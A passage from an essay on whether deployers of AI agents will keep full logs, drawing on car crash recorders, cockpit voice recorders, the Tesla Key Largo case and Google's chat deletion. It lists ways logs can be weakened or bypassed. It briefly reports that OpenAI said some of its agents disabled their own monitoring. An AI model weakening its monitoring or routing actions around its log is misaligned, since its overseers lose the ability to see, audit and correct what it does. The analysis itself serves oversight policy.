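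Toyota kept its recorders closed, which needs explaining if their data favoured the company. Its stated reason was that its reader was a prototype, which may be true. W. R. Haight, a collision investigator whom Anderson and Robbins interviewed, thought missing data need not mean concealment, because manufacturers had built these systems for airbags, not for reconstructing crashes. But he also thought Toyota would have been better off opening its recorders early.

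Another explanation is less innocent, but it doesn't require Toyota to have known of any defect. Even if 39 recordings in 40 cleared the company, the fortieth could cost more than the others saved, because a recording that shows driver error wins only one lawsuit, while one that shows a defect may help the owner of every car of that model. In the formula, h stands for the claims that arise only because the record exists, and it can be very large for a mass-produced product.

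Outsiders could not tell whether Toyota had bad evidence or was merely keeping its evidence to itself. "I'm not sure what Toyota records in their EDRs," a forensic engineer told WardsAuto in 2010. The economists' argument about silence implies that people should have assumed the worst. Many did, and they were wrong about most of the recorders that NHTSA later read. Favourable data did not end the litigation either. Toyota eventually agreed to a settlement worth more than $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota*. Companies settle for many reasons, but evidence helps a company less after two years of bad publicity than it would have on the first day.

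### The recorder that incriminated GM

GM had been far more open than Toyota, and its recorders eventually produced evidence against it. In September 2008, two teenagers died in Michigan when their Chevrolet Cobalt crashed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the recorder showed that the ignition switch had slipped out of the "run" position, which turned off the engine and disabled the airbags. Continental, which made the recorder, sent GM a confidential analysis in May 2009. Data from this and similar crashes contributed directly to GM's decision to recall 2.6 million cars, but GM did not issue the recall until 2014.

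Those five years show that a record doesn't guarantee prompt action, since GM had the analysis long before it acted on it. But the episode also partly supports the hopeful view, because manufacturers did not respond by removing their recorders. Three model years after the recall, 99.6% of new cars had one. The pending mandate may have discouraged manufacturers from removing them, and by then the recorder was part of the airbag module and the standard tools could read it. A company that has built its engineering around a record may find the record hard to give up, even after it has hurt the company.

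### What the view predicts for AI agents

If agents follow the same path, deployers will start keeping logs because their engineers cannot fix an agent without them, and the logs will contain what engineers need. GM took 25 years to get from recording airbag fuses to recording braking data. An agent's log could likewise be full of error codes and response times but omit the exact terms that a manager approved. Agent logs should start including such details sooner than GM's recorders did, because agents' arguments and results are already text and require no new sensor, though somebody still has to decide to keep them.

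The next use would be settling disputes with customers and suppliers, especially small, frequent ones where a quick look at the record is enough. In the bracket dispute, the furniture maker would want to show that the supplier's own system had accepted the order at $3.10. Companies with many such disputes should be the most willing to keep logs.

Deployers would also keep logs to blame someone else. If the document store had supplied last year's contract, the furniture maker could use the log to pass the bill to the company that ran the store. For the same reason, it would carefully record a user's instructions and any warnings the user ignored. It would have less reason to record that its own staff had removed a spending limit the week before. If this view is right, companies will keep plenty of logs, but in uneven detail, and will fight more often over who may read a log than over whether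 to keep one. Toyota, for example, kept fitting recorders throughout the years when it refused to open them.

The comparison with cars is weakest when an agent works alone. Car recorders cleared manufacturers so often because drivers make mistakes. Similarly, when an assistant drafts an email for a person to check, the log may show that the person changed the figures or approved them without looking. But nobody was supervising the purchasing agent that ran at two in the morning. Its log could still show that a supplier, a toolmaker or the agent's developer was at fault, but if none of them was, suspicion falls on the company that deployed the agent. As people supervise agents less, deployers can expect fewer of their logs to clear them, so the example of car manufacturers becomes a poorer guide to what deployers will do.

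## The view that the people and firms recorded will resist

Airline pilots' long dispute over cockpit voice recorders is the best evidence for a pessimistic view of AI logs, that people and companies will resist any record that could incriminate them. Pilots objected to the recorders before any airline had to carry one, and some of their unions still opposed longer recordings in 2024. Car makers fitted recorders without asking the drivers who would be recorded, but pilots were harder to ignore because they had strong unions and could switch the recorder off.

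### A recorder designed to forget

David Warren, a chemist at a government aeronautical laboratory in Melbourne, proposed a cockpit voice recorder in April 1954, after several mysterious crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner. His device would keep only two minutes of conversation, which made it small and cheap. *The ARL 'Black Box' Flight Recorder* (Sear, 2001) recounts that Warren expected crews to object to continuous recording and thought the two-minute limit would satisfy them. After a normal flight, he reasoned, taxiing in would take long enough for the device to erase everything they had said. A year later he criticised a rival design that took photographs, partly because he thought an "all-seeing eye" that kept every slight error would have a bad psychological effect on pilots.

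Warren's report drew no response for more than a year. By the end of 1957 he had a working prototype with a four-hour loop, but the Australian air force replied that it would yield "more expletives than explanations". In June 1960 an airliner crashed into the sea off Mackay in Queensland, killing all 29 people on board, and a public inquiry could not determine why. The government announced that airlines would have to record cockpit conversation. In March 1961 it set a deadline of January 1963 and promised that each recorder would have a device to erase the conversation after a successful flight. Australia was the first country to require this kind of recording, though eMelbourne dates the country's mandate for both voice and data recorders to 1967.

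The pilots' union is supposed to have said, "No plane would take off in Australia with Big Brother listening." Museums Victoria's *The Black Box Flight Recorder* and the BBC's *This little-known inventor has probably saved your life* repeat the line. Sear traced newspaper reports in which the union's position was milder. In December 1960 a union spokesman said pilots would object if the recorder "was used as a spy flying alongside the pilot". Three months later, when the government promised that recordings would be erased, he said the union supported recorders in principle. It accepted their use to investigate accidents that the crew had not survived, but not the use of recordings as evidence against pilots in court.

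A short loop nearly enforces that distinction by itself, because it tends to preserve the words of pilots who died and erase those of pilots who lived. A bad crash cuts the power, so the recorder stops and the last minutes survive. If the aircraft lands safely and the power stays on, the recorder soon overwrites the evidence.

In 1983, a man hijacked an airliner flying from Perth to Melbourne, and police wanted the cockpit recording to identify his voice. The airline refused to hand it over, so they seized it with a search warrant. Although the police were after the hijacker, not the crew, the Australian union authorised its president to tell every pilot in the country to deactivate the recorder if anyone managed to read the tape. The police could not decode it, and the following year Parliament gave crews legal protection.

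In the United States, the Federal Aviation Agency, the FAA's predecessor, first required cockpit voice recorders in June 1964. *Installation of Cockpit Voice Recorders in Large Airplanes* (1964) allowed the recorder to erase anything more than 30 minutes old and let each airline decide whether to add a button that erased the whole tape. The agency promised not to use recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, but noted that it could not bind the courts.

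At that time the airlines opposed the voice recorder too. Their association wanted the money and effort to go into better data recorders, and argued that recorded speech could mislead investigators. For example, a pilot might say that he could not see the approach lights, then see them a moment later and say nothing. The agency replied that a data recorder describes the aircraft, while only a voice recorder captures how the crew understood the situation. The airlines also disliked the deadline. One airline estimated that it would have to take 31 of its 105 turbine-powered aircraft out of service to meet it.

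The loop was short both because pilots objected and because the technology of the time limited how much a crash-proof recorder could hold. Solid-state memory later removed that limit, but the American minimum recording time rose very slowly.

### Twenty-five hours

In January 1996 an airliner hit the ground hard short of a runway at Nashville, climbed away and landed safely. By the time investigators obtained the recorder, it had recorded over the approach, the impact and the climb on its 30-minute tape. In December 1996 the NTSB asked for recorders to hold at least two hours, and the FAA adopted that minimum in 2008.

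Two hours was still too short for many events that nobody reported at once. FAA (2026) lists 17 accidents and incidents between 2002 and 2018 for which investigators lost the audio. They include engine fires, a bird strike and a collision with a tow tractor. An aircraft's recorder often keeps running after such events. Notification took 46 hours after the near-disaster over the San Francisco taxiway in 2017, and four days after a crew in Austin lost control of their aircraft's pitch during takeoff in 2013. In four days, an airliner in daily use might fill even a 25-hour recorder.

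The NTSB recommended 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in October 2018. Europe had already decided to require them on large aircraft built from January 2021, but the FAA said it had other priorities. In March 2023, after a series of close calls at American airports, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the cockpit audio from all six recent incidents had been lost. The FAA promised a rule that month and proposed one in December.

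A month later, on 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 climbing out of Portland, Oregon, lost a door plug, a panel that fills the space for an unused exit. The cabin depressurised, eight people suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. Nobody pulled the circuit breaker that would have stopped the voice recorder. Homendy said maintenance workers reached it only after about two hours (Cyprus Mail, *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder*, 2024). By then the recorder had overwritten the whole emergency. Investigators had wanted to hear how the crew coped, including their trouble communicating through oxygen masks.

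Another record was missing. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that Boeing's workers had opened the plug in the factory and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing's procedures required a written record of the removal, but nobody made one, and no worker admitted knowing who had opened the plug.

The NTSB blamed Boeing's missing records on confusing instructions and poor training, not concealment, and it judged Alaska Airlines' procedures for saving recordings ineffective. Alaska also supported the 25-hour rule. Companies lose a lot of evidence through disorganization, so we will overestimate resistance if we count every missing record as an example of it.

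Muddle can also last a long time. In 2003 the FAA advised airlines to add a checklist item for switching off the recorder after a reportable event. After the Alaska accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to require such instructions, in *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*. The FAA responded in July 2026 with another recommendation, according to Thurber's *FAA Safety Alert Recommends Aircraft Operators Save CVR Recordings* (2026).

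### The final rule and the retrofit

The airlines sided with the investigators this time. FLYING's *FAA Proposes Extending Cockpit Voice Recording to 25 Hours* reports that Airlines for America, the major carriers' association, supported the change in 2023. AVweb's *Mixed Reaction To 25-Hour CVR Rule* lists FedEx and the associations of regional and cargo airlines as supporters too. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), with 77,000 members, wanted stronger protections first. It asked that the NTSB keep accident recordings indefinitely, that nothing remain on a recorder returned to an airline, and that the law restrict the use of recordings in disciplinary cases. The Coalition of Airline Pilots Associations (CAPA), whose unions represent another 35,000 pilots, strongly opposed the rule, mainly because it feared that police and other outsiders would misuse the recordings.

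The FAA issued its final rule in February 2026. It applies only to new aircraft of types that already had to carry a voice recorder.

| Aircraft | Must record 25 hours if built from |
|---|---|
| Airliners, and other transport aircraft with 30 or more passenger seats | 16 May 2025 |
| Other aircraft of 59,525 pounds or more, with 29 seats or fewer | February 2027 |
| Lighter aircraft | February 2029 |

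Congress had set the first of these dates in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, so the FAA could not change it. The same act also requires airlines to have 25-hour recorders in their existing aircraft by May 2030. That requirement is separate from the FAA's rule and covers only airliners and similar large passenger and cargo aircraft. A small business jet built in 2020 falls under neither requirement.

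The FAA gave cost as one reason for leaving existing aircraft out. A 25-hour recorder adds at most $5,209 to the price of a new aircraft, but replacing a working recorder means buying a whole unit for around $25,000. Replacing them across the current fleet of 23,273 aircraft would cost about $582 million.

### The pilots' argument

The pilots' case against longer recording rests on four premises, and the investigators and the FAA answered some of them much better than others.

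*A longer recording exposes people who had nothing to do with the accident.* A 25-hour recorder can hold conversations from several earlier flights, and some pilots feared scrutiny of what they had said on them. The FAA pointed to aircraft that had flown several more flights after an incident before anyone reported it. A recorder that erased earlier flights to protect those pilots would also erase the evidence of such an incident.

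*Somebody will release or misuse the recording.* Homendy said that no public release had ever occurred in the NTSB's investigations, and the FAA said that it knew of no misuse by its own staff. ALPA's president, however, had complained that the law made the NTSB protect recordings but did not stop airlines from disclosing them. The FAA almost agreed, saying that it has no control over a recorder after returning it to the owner and that pilots should take their concerns to the airlines.

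*Employers, prosecutors and people who sue will use cockpit recordings to punish pilots.* The FAA cannot use the recordings to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's licence. That restriction dates from 1964, but it does not reassure a pilot who fears her employer or the police. The union for UPS pilots said that other countries were using recordings to treat accidents as crimes, and that federal law enforcement in the United States had also become involved in some investigations.

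*Crews who fear punishment will talk less, and flights will become less safe.* This premise is the most important because it turns a complaint about privacy into an argument about safety. Airlines train pilots to question each other and speak up about mistakes. A captain who thinks her employer may one day listen might keep a doubt to herself. The FAA replied only that the value to investigators outweighed the privacy concerns, and neither its summary of the comments nor its response cites any measurement of whether recording makes crews talk less. Pilots have worked with voice recorders since the 1960s, so recording doesn't make a cockpit unworkable. It is less clear whether 25-hour recordings would silence crews more than two-hour recordings did.

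The pilots' argument is strongest against giving recordings to employers and prosecutors, and ALPA's conditions were aimed at that. It is a weaker argument for a short recording loop, because overwriting destroys the recording for everyone, including the investigators whose work the unions say they support.

### What resistance achieved

The airlines' support fits the earlier formula, in which a keeper that bears only a small share of the loss is happy to record. A captain may lose her career if a recording shows that she ignored a warning. The airline may have to pay damages, but it would often owe them after a crash anyway, and the recording could help it prevent another. The equipment is also cheap, at no more than $22.8 million for all scheduled airlines over 20 years by the FAA's estimate. The airlines were much less enthusiastic in 1964, when they had to ground aircraft to comply.

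The pilots never managed to stop voice recording, and they won very little in 2026, when the FAA responded to comments by giving makers of smaller aircraft more time but changed nothing for the pilots. The unions had more success earlier, when they obtained erasure in Australia and helped to win limits on how others could use the recordings. They can't be credited with every delay, though. The FAA took 12 years to lengthen recordings from 30 minutes to two hours, and it does not attribute the wait to the unions in its own account of that period.

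Cockpit video is still not mandatory, though it would reveal much more than sound. After Air India flight 171 crashed in June 2025, people drew opposite conclusions from a pilot's recorded denial that he had cut off the fuel. An Indian pilots' association condemned the "unfounded insinuation of pilot suicide". The Air Current argued that good video would have made the investigation quicker and more conclusive. That is probably true, but a pilot could reasonably conclude from the same episode that such insinuations follow when the public gets hold of a fragment of a recording.

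### Firms that fear their own records

Companies have reasons to avoid creating evidence that could be used against them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote legal advice published on the website FindLaw in 2016 about an engineer who notices a possible liability in a design and emails his supervisor. He thinks he is helping, but the email may later implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises". Casper and colleagues point out that the lawyers wrote "when" and not "if". They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, decided on appeal in 1981, as a case that a company lost partly because of its internal communications about risk. They argue that without a legal duty to document dangers, companies will tend to suppress such documents.

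This is good evidence of the incentive but weaker evidence of what companies do, because engineers can ignore their lawyers. Casper and colleagues think the law could reverse the incentive. If developers had to document risks, and courts and the public could examine the records, a developer would look better by taking precautions than by writing nothing down. One of their proposals would let courts compare a developer's documentation with its competitors'. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed had adopted this proposal by February 2025.

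The FindLaw advice is hard to apply to AI agents. An engineer can phone instead of emailing, but many agents write out text as part of doing the work. Suppose the purchasing agent's reasoning trace for the bracket order had included the sentence "this contract may be out of date, but the instruction is to keep costs down". The supplier's lawyer would treat it much like the engineer's email. Yet the trace might not reflect how the model reached its decision, so the furniture maker could object that the sentence was misleading as well as damaging. The airlines made a similar objection in 1964 with their example of the approach lights. I expect companies to accept records of emails and orders, which they need for their accounts, more readily than records of reasoning.

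More recent legal advice assumes that AI records will exist. Cox and Dabdoub (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'*, warn companies that they may be "quietly manufacturing a new category of discoverable records". They are litigators writing in a sponsored article, so they have some interest in alarming companies, but they also cite recent rulings. They imagine a manager who pastes internal emails into a consumer AI tool on her own device and asks it to summarise the company's legal risk. When a lawsuit follows, the other side requests her prompts and the tool's outputs, settings and logs.

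Cox and Dabdoub recommend approved tools for legal and other sensitive work, with access controls and clear rules on retention. They advise companies to treat everything outside those tools as an ordinary business record that opponents can obtain. They also want companies to know where their AI records are, so that they can preserve them when a dispute begins. They do not tell companies to stop recording. A company that followed this advice would still have logs, probably with fewer stray records and better control over the rest, although the same control would make it easier to choose a short retention period.

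### Who takes the pilot's place

The people who appear in an AI agent's log may object to it, even though the agent itself cannot join a union or lose a licence. In the bracket dispute, the colleague who wrote the standing order could take the blame for setting no limit on price changes. If the agent had asked for approval, the log might show that the purchasing manager approved the request four seconds after it appeared. These employees have the same reasons to worry as the pilots, and recording may also make them less candid. A manager who knows that her employer will read every instruction may stop telling the agent about her doubts.

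Most people whose work AI agents record have less power to resist than pilots do. An airline cannot fly without pilots, and pilots can reach the recorder's circuit breaker. A purchasing clerk usually has no say in how her employer configures an agent. Open resistance is therefore more likely in organised professions such as medicine, where employers depend on people who are hard to replace. Other employees may do their risky work where the agent cannot record it.

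When an agent works unsupervised, the log mainly exposes the company that deployed it. It shows which limits the company set, which warnings it ignored and whether anyone checked the results. The company has the most to fear from the record, as the pilots did in aviation, but it also controls whether the record exists, as the airlines did. The airlines eventually sided with the investigators against the pilots. A company that dislikes its own log faces no such opposition internally, except perhaps from the engineers who need the log to fix the agent. If it can simply change a setting, it also doesn't need to argue with a regulator in public, as the pilots did.

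## The view that logs will be kept but made less informative

A company that fears its own log can degrade it instead of deleting it, leaving out whatever is likely to decide a dispute. On this view, most deployers will end up with degraded logs, some by design and others because nobody thought about evidence when choosing the settings. A degraded log still gives engineers most of the operating benefit, B in the formula, while exposing fewer of the mistakes that lead to extra claims. It also satisfies a customer or regulator who asks only whether a log exists.

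This view is hard to test because nearly every gap in a log has an innocent explanation, and that explanation is often true.

### Six ways to weaken a log

Some actions never reach the recorder. The electronic logging devices in American trucks record driving time automatically but rely on the driver to enter other work, such as loading. A driver who unloads for four hours and enters the time as rest leaves no visible gap in the log. An agent's log has the same weakness if it covers only the tools that the company connected to the recorder. If the purchasing agent wrote its own script to email the bracket supplier, the log might contain the order but not the email that changed the price.

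A log can record details too coarsely. To protect drivers' privacy, US rules have a truck's logging device store its position only to within about a mile, or about ten miles when the driver is using the truck for a personal trip. An agent's log could similarly store a hash of each prompt (a short fingerprint computed from the text) instead of the text itself. Anyone who still has the prompt can check it against the hash, but nobody can recover the prompt from the hash.

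Sampling and smoothing lose whatever happens between readings. In November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus lost its tail fin after taking off from New York and crashed, killing 265 people. The NTSB concluded that the first officer's rapid rudder movements had overloaded the fin. But the flight data recorder had stored a smoothed version of the rudder's position, so investigators had to reconstruct the movements that mattered most, though nobody had meant to hide them. The equivalent for an agent is a log that keeps one request in 100, which ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* describes as a defensible engineering decision that is ruinous for evidence. Such a log would have a 1 in 100 chance of including the bracket order.

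Short retention erases a record before anyone knows it matters, as happened to the cockpit audio from the near-disaster at San Francisco. A provider that deletes logs after 30 days can lose an agent's record in the same way.

A format can keep outsiders from reading a record, as when Toyota had only one laptop in the United States that could read its recorders. Plain text can also be hard to use if there is a lot of it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted failures in synthetic agent logs and searched for them. When they searched an ordinary log for the safety check that had judged a harmful action, they got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. In a log with labelled fields, the same search returned only the right entry. They chose the queries themselves, so the gap may be smaller in a real investigation, but a company that hands over an unlabelled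 log still leaves its opponent with a lot to sift through.

A log may also keep every record but lose the connections between them. Suppose the furniture maker's log shows that the purchasing manager approved something at 4:50 p.m. and that the agent ordered brackets at 2:15 a.m. the next day. Unless an identifier ties the approval to the order, no one can tell from the log whether she approved the price of that order. A log may also show that the model answered but not which version. According to Tesla, a lost connection of this kind kept the company from finding the most important evidence about a fatal crash.

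### The crash file that Tesla could not find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

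After a crash, a Tesla packages data from its cameras and computers into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla can use the snapshot to make an "augmented" video, which shows what the car's systems detected and planned to do. The car in Key Largo sent its snapshot within minutes and received an automatic acknowledgement. It then marked its own copy for deletion, which Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* was standard practice for Teslas. From then on, Tesla held the only copy that anyone could easily read.

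The police were the first to ask for the data, and their investigator, David Riso, testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and dictated the letter he should write instead. According to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcript, Tesla responded with call logs and the owner's manual but not the snapshot. Riso then took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that statement after finding evidence against it.

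Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, Angulo sued in 2022, and the court joined their cases. From May 2023 they asked for the crash data and the augmented video. Tesla replied that it had found some camera footage and diagnostic data but no snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) records Tesla's explanation. Tesla's system normally lists each snapshot under the identifier of the car's Autopilot computer, then distributes the contents across its servers under a second identifier for the trip. Tesla said it had searched for both, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

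In August 2024 the Florida Highway Patrol returned the two computers to the plaintiffs after keeping them for five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, whom the plaintiffs had hired, objected because starting the computer could trigger a software update and overwrite the file. He worked from a copy of the computer's memory instead, and within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla then admitted that the file had been on its servers all along.

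In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom refused the plaintiffs' request to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to declare the car defective. Such severe penalties required compelling proof of bad faith, which the plaintiffs did not provide. Bloom called Tesla's failure negligent, but she was not persuaded that the company had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. She also noted that the plaintiffs had all the data three months before trial, and she ordered Tesla to pay what they had spent on getting and testing it. Electrek treats the same events as a deliberate cover-up. There was some evidence for this, because a Tesla software manager testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

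At the trial, both sides relied on the recovered data. The augmented video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, the car was roughly two seconds from the vehicle and one second from the pedestrian. Tesla's lawyer argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and told the jury that the company would "never think about hiding" such helpful evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyer pointed out that the car had not warned McGee that the road was ending. Electrek adds that Autopilot stayed on even though the car's map marked the area as restricted for automatic steering.

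In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, which left the company owing $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial partly because the jury had heard evidence about the missing data, which Tesla called irrelevant and prejudicial, as Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports. It is unclear how much this evidence affected the verdict. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a significant effect. Two experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) instead emphasised Tesla's marketing, its weak monitoring of drivers, and its failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads.

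Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which disputes both the company's liability and the size of the punitive award. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

Given the judge's findings, this is weak evidence that companies degrade records on purpose, but much better evidence of how much everyone else depends on the record keeper's searches. The plaintiffs got the snapshot only because a physical computer had survived in police storage. An agent that runs on a provider's servers leaves no such computer for others to search. If the furniture maker's provider looked in the wrong index and reported that it had no log for the night of the bracket order, the supplier would probably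 have to accept that answer.

### Google's disappearing chats

Google's handling of its internal chats is stronger evidence of what a company may do when it decides how long to keep its records and expects to be sued. In 2008, Google made its chats "off the record" by default, and in the memo announcing the change to staff, it mentioned the lawsuits and regulators it was facing. For years, one-to-one chats between employees disappeared after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on.

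Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its app store in August 2020. Google told employees who might have evidence to preserve their relevant chats, but it left chat deletion on and let each employee decide what was relevant. Google argued that people used chat mostly for trivial matters and that keeping everything would be a burden. Judge James Donato rejected this in March 2023. He found that Google could have turned on chat history for all these employees but chose not to, and that it intended to prevent its opponents from getting the chats. In some surviving chats, employees asked one another to turn history off before discussing sensitive subjects.

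Donato allowed the jury to assume that the lost chats would have hurt Google, and in December 2023 the jury found for Epic on every claim. The federal government won its two antitrust cases against Google on the evidence that remained, and the judges criticised Google's conduct but did not penalise it. Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, wrote that a company that leaves employees to identify and preserve evidence does so "at its own peril". He imposed no sanction because one would not have changed his decision. Leonie Brinkema took a similar approach in April 2025, when she ruled against Google over advertising technology.

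By then Google had already turned chat history on for employees whose messages it had to preserve. It did so in early 2023, while facing requests for sanctions, which suggests that storage costs had never been much of an obstacle.

These cases show that a sophisticated company will keep a convenient deletion setting well into a lawsuit, but they cover only one company, whose opponents could afford to investigate. Google could also run its app store without yesterday's chats, whereas a deployer that erased its agent's logs every 24 hours would have trouble fixing the agent. Deployers are therefore more likely to delete selectively, keeping error codes and response times for months but letting prompts, approvals and reasoning traces expire.

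### Is a log the first draft of a defence?

ComplexDiscovery, a publication on legal evidence, presents a fictional tutorial in which a student argues that an agent's log is "the first draft of its operator's defense" and a tutor questions the claim.

The student argues that somebody chose what the log would contain long before the dispute, and that the people who set retention periods have often attended briefings on the cost of lawsuits. For example, a log may record who approved an action and when, but not how long the request had been on the screen. The company can then prove that a manager approved the bracket order without leaving any way to prove that she took four seconds to do it.

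The tutor accepts that somebody designed the log but not that they designed it as a defence. Engineers who never think about court make most of these design choices. Every business record also has an author with interests, and American evidence rules already let a court exclude a record prepared in an untrustworthy way. The student ends up with the narrower claim that a log is evidence of what an agent did only to the extent that the company discloses how it designed the log.

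The narrower claim fits the history of recorders better. GM designed its crash recorder to help its engineers, but the recorder later helped to expose GM's faulty ignition switch, so it served the company very poorly as a defence.

The tutorial is most useful on missing entries. If a log has no entry for opening a file, a company may argue that its agent never opened it. That inference is sound only if the log would have recorded the action, and the company is the party that knows whether it would have. The student thinks the company should have to prove that the log would have recorded it, but admits to knowing of no court decision that says so.

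### Telling thrift from evasion

Companies have legitimate reasons to record less. Storage and processing cost money, recording can slow an agent down, and prompts may contain customers' medical details or employees' complaints. A company that wants to avoid creating evidence can give the same reasons, so an investigator will rarely be able to tell from the log alone why the company recorded less.

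The timing of a decision is better evidence of why a company made it. If a company cut retention from a year to 30 days when its storage bill doubled, the bill supports its explanation. The explanation is less convincing if the company made the same cut a week after an angry letter from a supplier. ComplexDiscovery therefore recommends asking for the history of the log's design as well as the log: past versions of its specification, dated changes to the retention policy, and the settings for sampling and redaction. It expects companies to object most to handing over the settings, because they show what the log could have recorded and perhaps that someone changed them after a dispute was foreseeable. Staff may even have written down their reason in the internal tickets where they decided to stop recording something.

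What the company cut also matters, because someone trying to save money would start with bulky material, such as copies of every web page the agent read. A record of how long a manager spent on an approval takes up only a few bytes. In tests of the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, a structured, tamper-evident entry took up 512 bytes and typically added a delay of about 48 millionths of a second. Full documents would take much more space, but a company can't plausibly blame cost for leaving out who approved what. A company concerned about privacy should remove personal details from all its records, whether they help or hurt the company. It might also encrypt the records or limit who can read them, which protects people without destroying evidence.

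Another sign is whether the company uses data that it says it cannot supply. The plaintiffs' lawyer in the Key Largo case claimed that Tesla had used the snapshot in its own analysis of the crash. If so, it is hard to believe that Tesla honestly could not locate it, though Bloom did not find that Tesla had hidden anything.

How a company responds to a court order may be the clearest sign. In a separate Florida case, a judge ordered Tesla in September and November 2023 to produce documents. Tesla delivered 123,000 pages of testing material in July 2025, four days before a hearing on whether to punish it. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that the judge found Tesla had acted willfully or with "deliberate disregard" of his orders. Two courts thus reached opposite findings about Tesla within about six months, so its reputation alone would have been a poor guide to either case.

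Companies will often have mixed motives for restricting access to logs. Greentheonly says that Tesla has since tightened access to its cars' crash data and that he could not recover the Key Largo file today. Locking out hackers is ordinary good security, but it also locks out an expert working for a crash victim. A deployer that encrypts its agent's log and keeps the only key similarly locks out its opponents.

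### What a tamper-evident log cannot prove

One response is to make logs that nobody can secretly alter. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed a system in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. At regular intervals, the system also publishes a hash of the latest batch on a public blockchain, which prevents the company from replacing the whole log with a different one. The full system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and substitution they tried.

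Its guarantee covers only what reaches the log. If the agent sent an email through its own script, the log would have no entry for it, and the chain would still look intact. The designers say completeness is not one of their goals. Their system can detect a missing whole batch, but not an event that someone suppressed before it was recorded. An attacker who takes over the computer can write false entries from then on. The system also leaves out reasoning traces, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log them.

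The threat to a log can come from the agent as well as its owner. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them, according to the ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

Even a complete and genuine log may not contain the fact in dispute. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, imagines two agents at one firm. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. The firm has broken the rules only if information from the documents reached a message, and a list of the agents' actions does not record where a message's contents came from.

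Janssen gives four questions that a bare list of actions cannot answer. Versions of all four could arise at the furniture maker.

| Question | What an unaltered list of actions shows | What an answer also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent have authority to change the price? | It sent the new price, and no rule blocked it | The limits of its authority, and whether anyone had withdrawn it by that night |
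| Could a manager have stopped the order? | When the agent placed the order | Who had the power to stop it, and how long they had |
| Did the agent use a rival supplier's confidential quote? | It read the quote and later sent an email | A link between the quote and the wording or price in the email |
| Did the email give away protected personal data? | A message left the company | A label showing which data was protected and that the recipient was an outsider |

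Janssen concludes that a log must label events in terms that match the legal question and record how those events relate to one another. He does not claim this is enough, since a company could apply the labels falsely. He predicts that adding more entries of the same kind will help less and less. To test these ideas, he plans to give three panels of experts the same cases with different kinds of log, but he has not reported results.

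## The view that logs will be kept if their use is restricted

Some airlines record far more about ordinary flights than the law requires, and their pilots' unions help them analyse the data. The unions agreed because there are limits on who may use the data and for what. On this view, companies and their staff would accept full logs of AI agents on similar terms.

In the formula, a complete ban on using a log in court removes the legal terms and leaves only B − C, the operating benefit minus the cost. The company in case 2 would otherwise lose $1.4m a year by keeping a log. Under a ban it would gain $0.1m, so it would keep one, but the people it harmed couldn't use the log to prove their claims.

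### Limits on the use of cockpit recordings

Congress restricted the use of cockpit recordings in 1982 and rewrote the limits in 1990. Under section 1114 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the NTSB may not release the audio to the public, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident.

Under Section 1154 of the U.S. Code, someone suing over a crash generally cannot obtain the recording through discovery. A judge may make an exception only after reviewing the recording in private and deciding that the available transcript is not enough for a fair trial. The judge must then restrict the recording to that case and to the people who need it there, and must seal it if it becomes evidence. The section also bars anyone from using the NTSB's accident report in a suit for damages.

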